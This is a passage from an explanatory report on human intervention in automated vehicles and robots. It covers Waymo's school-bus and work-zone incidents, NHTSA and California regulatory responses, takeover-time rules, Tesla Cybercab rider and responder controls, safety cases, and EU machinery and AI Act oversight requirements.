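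Neither series has led to a reported collision. Waymo told NHTSA that no collisions had resulted from the school-bus defect, and that the sensors for detecting people kept working while a car passed a bus. A car that misreads the bus's signals can still brake for a child it detects, but drivers have to stop for school buses partly because children may step out from where nobody can see them. The girl in Santa Monica, for example, ran out from between two vehicles.

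Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions or injuries from the spring incursions, and Waymo says there were none in November either. The six incidents in Phoenix, seven in the Bay Area and three near Burlingame make 16. If each carried the same independent risk of a collision, 16 without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 17% per incident. A much smaller risk would still be unacceptable to people working in a closed lane.

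### What regulators could see and do

When NHTSA opened its evaluation in October 2025, it listed one incident, which it had learned of from the news, and none reported by the manufacturer. The federal crash-reporting order does not cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anything. Waymo's monitoring had meanwhile detected a car that drove on before a bus had retracted its stop arm. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA considered other incidents highly likely, but it had to ask the company for details.

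NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered, an explanation of the software's decisions and any video of remote assistance. For incidents that companies did not otherwise have to report, it also requested video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it. Failing to respond fully could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

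NHTSA can therefore compel a company to hand over evidence, but much of that evidence comes from the company under investigation. Austin's cameras mattered so much because they gave the agency a count that did not depend on Waymo. A district without cameras would have had little to report. Video filmed by passengers in another vehicle also drew attention to the incident on Interstate 280.

Opening a recall query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. NHTSA is also looking for the causes of the later incidents, and it may then press for a new or wider recall. The process is slow; the evaluation before the query took more than a year, against a target of eight months. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email of 24 November 2025, the director of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school times or planned to. The director did not order a stop,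 and Waymo kept driving.

California acted six days after the Burlingame incident. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues the permits that driverless cars need, and it can change the permit conditions without first proving a defect in the software. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, the department can impose targeted restrictions on a fleet, and police can cite a company for its cars' traffic violations. That summary comes from a Freedom Bunker repost, *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), not from the text of the rules.

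Targeted restrictions make it easier for a regulator to act early. In 2023 the department suspended Cruise's whole driverless permit. In 2026 Waymo lost access to freeways but kept its service on city streets, where it provides most of its rides, so acting on a few incidents was much less disruptive. Citations are less likely to change a company's behaviour because the fines are small, but they create a record that outsiders can check.

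The department will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Showing that the updated software can handle the Burlingame closure would be poor evidence of this. Staged closures that Waymo's engineers had not seen beforehand would be a better test.

During the incident on 6 November, the police physically blocked the car. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the Highway Patrol had not communicated with Waymo about the incident, but not whether officers had tried. A phone call might not have worked in time, because someone at Waymo would have had to identify the car, understand the situation and make the car stay back while officers were already holding traffic on a freeway. Blocking the car was quicker, but it put patrol cars in front of a vehicle whose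 next move the officers could not predict.

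## What would keep people able to intervene?

The best-supported designs either brake automatically or let almost anyone stop a machine and make it hard to restart. Warnings, stop buttons and phone lines help mainly when the danger is many seconds away. Laws now require some of these designs, but Europe regulates cars and factory robots separately. American car standards still require a foot brake, which Tesla's newest robotaxi does not have.

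### Emergency braking that stays on

A carmaker can keep ordinary automatic emergency braking active while another system drives. The braking system monitors the path ahead with its own sensors and brakes if a collision is close, regardless of the driving software's output. Uber had switched this protection off in its test cars and restored it only after the death in Tempe.

The main evidence is that the car usually missed the pedestrian when Volvo simulated that crash. The NTSB notes that the simulated pedestrian always walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Real people sometimes stop, turn back or start to run. Volvo's system could also slow the car by at most 28 mph before it hit a pedestrian, so it was a backup for city streets, not freeways.

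A backup is most useful if it fails in different circumstances from the main system. If both rely on the same cameras, sun glare may blind both. False alarms are also a danger, since a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. Emergency braking only prevents collisions with things ahead. It would not have kept the Waymo in Austin from passing a school bus, or helped the woman already underneath the Cruise robotaxi.

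### Ten seconds to take over

A level 3 car can hand the driving back to a person, so the length of the warning matters. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 system for motorways and similar roads. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation. The system was originally limited to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), amendments in force since January 2023 allow speeds of up to 130 km/h and lane changes.

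When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a request called a transition demand. The driver then normally has at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself, although a severe fault can make it begin sooner. MarkLines, which reproduces the regulation's introduction, says the car must switch off any film or game on its built-in displays as soon as it makes the request. The driver can also override the system at any time.

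At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. If nobody responds and the car then brakes at 4 m/s², roughly the most the regulation normally permits for this kind of stop, it needs another 160 metres. A system can give ten seconds' notice of a motorway exit on its map, but it usually can't detect an obstacle half a kilometre ahead, so it has to handle a sudden hazard by itself. The ten seconds are therefore mainly a requirement for the software, which must keep driving safely while the person gets ready to take over. The Xiaomi driver in China had two to four seconds, and his car could not drive safely without him.

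Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in experiments. But the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took far longer when there was no emergency, so some people will miss the deadline. Their cars will then stop, possibly in a motorway lane. Even a driver who grabs the wheel after nine seconds may not yet understand the situation.

Driver assistance offers no such period. The UN rule for those systems, published on EUR-Lex, leaves responsibility with the driver throughout.

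Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" while an authorised system drives, and they cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The company behind the system is responsible for that, and commits an offence if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds safety information from them. After a transition demand (an alert to take control), the user keeps this protection until they take control or the transition period ends. They then have a driver's responsibilities, even if they have not touched the wheel. The car must still be able to cope safely with a user who doesn't respond.

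If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to oversee it and respond to problems. The Act does not set a single takeover time for all systems. Much of the Act depends on detailed regulations, and the government has aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. No court has yet had to decide how to treat someone who takes over just before a crash.

This division of responsibility is fairer than the one Vasquez faced in Arizona because the law starts from what the person has been asked to do and when, although it does not help the person react any faster.

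### A second person on board

A second safety operator can notice both a hazard and that the first operator has stopped looking. Uber's supervisors could not reliably catch inattentive operators. At its Tempe centre, 16 supervisors were responsible for 254 operators, according to the NTSB, and the company could not document how often managers checked the video.

Vasquez looked towards the console 34% of the time the car was moving. If two operators each did that independently, both would be looking away about 12% of the time. In practice their attention would not be independent, because they might talk to each other or each assume the other was watching. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what an automated system indicates, affects teams as well as individuals. Nobody has measured how many crashes a second operator prevents. Having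 one in early testing still makes sense, since a colleague would have seen the phone.

A robotaxi company can't run a viable business if it pays two people to sit in every car. A compromise is to have staff follow close behind. Motional (2026), in its plan for emergency crews in Nevada, lists staff in the front seat or in a car directly behind as the first point of contact. Staff in the following car can't prevent a crash that is two seconds away, but they can look underneath the vehicle before it moves again.

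### Who may cancel a stop?

Remote staff can do more harm by releasing a stopped car than by stopping a slow-moving one. The categories that Shi and colleagues review put both actions under remote intervention, but a company could give its staff different powers over each. It could let any agent start or confirm a stop, but let no one cancel a safety stop alone.

Factories have for decades followed the principle that anyone can stop a robot, but only the worker who put a padlock on its power switch should remove the padlock.

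In Austin, one agent's "No" was enough to send a Waymo past a school bus. Requiring a second agent to agree could prevent some of these mistakes. To use invented figures, suppose an agent wrongly cancels a stop once in 200 times. If a second agent made mistakes independently, both would be wrong once in 40,000 times. But they would probably be looking at the same pictures, which makes them more likely to make the same mistake. If the second agent repeated the first one's mistake one time in five, the car would wrongly set off once in 1,000 times, still a fifth as often as with one agent. No company has published a trial of such a rule.

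The second agent should see the preceding several seconds of video but not the first agent's answer. If passing traffic hid the bus's lights when the question was asked, earlier footage might have shown them.

The rule would add little work on a normal day. In the earlier example, 1,000 cars kept about eight agents busy, and giving a tenth of the cars' requests a second answer would take less than one more agent. But during a power cut, the rule would lengthen a queue that was already too long, and a waiting car may be blocking an ambulance. The rule would make most sense for stops where a wrong "go" could kill someone, such as at a school bus, at a railway crossing or after a possible collision with a pedestrian. A police officer at the scene could count as the second person.

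### A direct line for the police

Police and firefighters often know something the fleet operator doesn't, such as that a road has just closed. A direct phone line lets them tell the operator, but only if there are enough staff to answer it during the worst emergencies, as Waymo's line showed during San Francisco's power cut.

It also takes time to explain which car is causing the problem. A message that closes an area to the whole fleet would avoid this. A California law passed in 2024 requires companies, from July 2026, to direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message. That is quick enough for a fire that will block a street for hours, but too slow for officers who see a robotaxi approaching, like those who used their patrol cars as a barrier on Interstate 280 in November 2026.

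Such a channel needs protection against impostors, because a false message could empty a district of robotaxis or send them all down one street. But every security check slows the channel down. Officers also should not have to remember a different number for each company.

### The case for removing the controls

Much of the evidence about drivers weighs against relying on people to intervene, because they are often the weaker backup. Most drivers in the Autopilot crashes hardly braked, although many had time, and Waymo's driverless cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. A robotaxi passenger may be asleep, drunk or unable to drive, and could cause a crash by grabbing the wheel. Even Bainbridge, who explained the operator's difficulties, wanted an automatic response wherever a process could fail within seconds.

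Tesla's Cybercab has two seats and normally no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Paid rides began in Austin on 3 September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026) reports that at the launch, the site manager said Tesla had designed the car around the passenger, and the speakers stressed that it was safer than a human driver. The car had only just entered public service, so there was little driverless experience to support that comparison.

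American carmakers certify their own vehicles without prior government approval. On the day of the Cybercab launch, NHTSA opened an audit query, an inquiry into whether a manufacturer has followed the safety standards. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA puts the number of cars at about 1,000 and asks what data Tesla relied on and how much the certification depended on treating some standards as inapplicable.

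The hardest standard for Tesla to meet is Standard 135, which requires a driver to apply the service brakes with a foot control. In International Business Times Australia's *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, says he sees no reasonable reading of the standard under which the car could comply. Philip Koopman expected Tesla to try a "creative interpretation" that regulators might take years to resolve while the cars kept running.

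NHTSA followed up with a special order containing 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. NHTSA asked, among other things, whether Tesla certified the car with temporary controls and then removed them. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla answered by the extended deadline of 30 October but marked the whole file confidential. Outsiders therefore don't know its legal argument. NHTSA had not said that the car failed any standard, and its chief counsel decides whether Tesla must publish a version of the file, according to *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* (UA.News).

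Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxi also lacks driver's controls, applied for an exemption instead. NHTSA granted it in August 2026 for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026), from the minor trade publication Primary Ignition, explains that Zoox had to argue that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met the standards. NHTSA has also proposed changing the brake rule for automated vehicles, but Primary Ignition expects no change before 2028.

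Breaking the foot-brake rule would not show that the Cybercab is dangerous, because a brake pedal does little for a passenger who is not watching the road. The critics' stronger argument is that the exemption route makes a company justify the missing controls to a regulator before it carries the public, whereas self-certification lets it skip that step.

### What people in and around a Cybercab can still do

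Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes several ways to end a ride.

| Passenger's action | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Touch "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app | Stops at the roadside as soon as it safely can, which may take longer on a highway |
| Press the Stop button between the ceiling lights | Makes an immediate request to pull over, ends the ride and connects the passenger to support |
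| Pull the door lever all the way up | Releases the door and stops in its lane, or may pull over instead at high speed |
| Call support | Connects the passenger to a Tesla representative by voice |

These controls send the software a request rather than applying the brakes directly, and the software chooses how to carry it out. That is sensible when the passenger feels ill or the car is heading the wrong way, but much less reassuring when the software has misunderstood the road. A passenger who sees a work zone ahead on a freeway, as Elliot Slade did in a Waymo, may have time to press the button, but the car may also take longest to respond there. Tesla reserves the lever for immediate danger and warns that ending a trip improperly can cause an accident. These controls are also no help when the car is empty.

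Emergency crews have more options once the car has stopped. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) tells them to:

1. Phone Tesla, or talk through the speakers on the door pillars, and request immobilisation.
2. Block the car in front, behind and at the sides, where its cameras can see the obstruction. If nobody answers the call, they should do this first.
3. Chock the wheels.
4. Open a door and keep it open, or unbuckle the passenger's seat belt.
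5. Wait for Tesla to confirm that the car will not drive itself before doing much more.

Crews can disable the car completely by cutting a cable loop. The main loop is under the hood. While the car has power, Tesla has to open the hood remotely or send someone. If the car has no power, crews can open the hood with a 48-volt supply, but not a 12-volt one. They can also cut through the trim behind the right-hand seat to reach a second loop, so they can disable the car without Tesla's help, though slowly.

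Moving the car is harder. Tesla's *Cybercab rescue sheet* tells responders to request control from Tesla while in uniform and ready to show identification to a camera. They can then move the car with an on-screen joystick. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026) reports that two passengers found the joystick on their screens in the first week, but the lock kept them from moving the car. If the joystick is unavailable, crews may have to push the car, according to Gizmodo's *First responders may have to push Tesla's Cybercabs*.

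After the Austin shooting, a police officer got into a stalled Waymo and drove it out of the way. A Cybercab has no steering wheel, so the officer would have had to make a call and pass an identity check first. MarketScale's *Tesla's Cybercab is live in Austin* notes that this process has to work during a collision, power loss or network outage. Removing the controls therefore matters little while the car is moving, but rather more once it has stopped in the wrong place. A simple control that emergency crews could unlock on the spot, without a network, would restore most of the ability to intervene that Tesla removed.

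### A safety case that outsiders check

Every design above depends on assumptions, such as an agent answering correctly or a firefighter getting through on the phone. In a safety case, the company writes these assumptions down. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. The company states a claim, gives the reasoning and attaches the evidence for each step. If Uber had written "the operator will brake in an emergency", a reviewer could have asked for proof, which the company did not have. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond needed the same scrutiny.

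Two UN regulations adopted on 24 June 2026 use this approach for automated driving systems. One is UN Regulation 185, for countries where an authority approves new vehicles, and the other is a global technical regulation that countries such as the United States could write into their own law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system, test by simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring and reporting after the cars go into service. Each country still has to apply the rules before they are binding there.

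An important weakness of the approach is that it leaves a lot to the reviewers' judgement, while the company writes the safety case and holds most of the data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the UN forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Even a persuasive safety case may go out of date with the next software update. In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not definitive validation of the technology.

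Tests with a clear pass mark would help. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* proposes federal tests for school buses, red lights, crosswalks and railway crossings. He accepts that a road test can't prove a car safe, but the tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and give regulators firmer grounds for a recall. He also suggests penalty points for repeated violations, which could force a company to stop driving in certain situations. California's freeway ban had a similar effect without a points system.

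Independent review has made little progress in the United States. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety assessments and that NHTSA evaluate them. According to Koopman's list, which he calls slightly dated, the NTSB rated NHTSA's response unacceptable.

### The rules for factory robots

The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers robot arms and mobile factory robots, but not ordinary road vehicles. Like the directive, it requires that whoever starts a machine can make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or that the controls prevent a start while somebody is there. This requirement bears directly on deaths like the one in Goseong.

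The regulation also requires a supervisory function for mobile machines that drive themselves. A remote supervisor must be able to see what the machine is doing, stop it and move it to a safe position, and must receive an alert when a dangerous situation requires intervention. The machine must not run unless this function is active. Like a robotaxi's request for help, the alert comes only if the machine has detected the danger.

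Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output, stop it with a button or something similar, and remain aware of automation bias. The last requirement is probably the least useful, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Article 14 also requires two people to separately confirm certain biometric identifications. No equivalent rule applies to remote assistants who release a stopped car.

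The AI Act leaves cars mainly to EU vehicle law, but the EU must take requirements such as human oversight (Article 14) into account when it writes future vehicle rules. The Act can also apply to factory robots when AI performs a safety function. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the duties for AI in products. Lawmakers also wanted less overlap with product law, so robot makers may meet these requirements mainly through the machinery rules.

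| Rule | Road vehicles | Factory robots | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 lane keeping | No | In force since 2021 |
| UN Regulation 185 and the global technical regulation | Automated driving systems | No | Adopted June 2026 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Yes, in Great Britain | No | Passed 2024; full scheme planned for late 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | No | Yes | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
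| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Only indirectly | In some cases | Duties for products postponed to August 2028 |

### Matching the design to the person

The times below come from the accidents and rules described so far, and they are rough.

| Who intervenes | What they need to know | Time available | Design that supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver using assistance | That the car has missed a hazard | Often 2 to 10 seconds | Gaze monitoring, with emergency braking as a backup |
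| Driver of a level 3 car | That they must take over, and why | Normally at least 10 seconds | Transition demand, then an automatic stop |
| Safety operator | What the software has detected and plans to do | Up to 5.6 seconds in Tempe | Early alert, second operator, active emergency braking |
| Passenger | How and where the car will stop | Too little in a sudden emergency; otherwise minutes | Stop button and voice line |
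| Police or fire crew | That the car will stay still, or how to move it | Seconds if it is moving; minutes if stopped | Fleet-wide road closure, controls that work without a network |
| Remote assistant | What happened before the question | As long as the car can safely wait | Recent video, and a second person to cancel a safety stop |
| Worker inside a robot cell | That nobody can restart the robot | Under a second once a fast arm moves | Personal lockout before entry |
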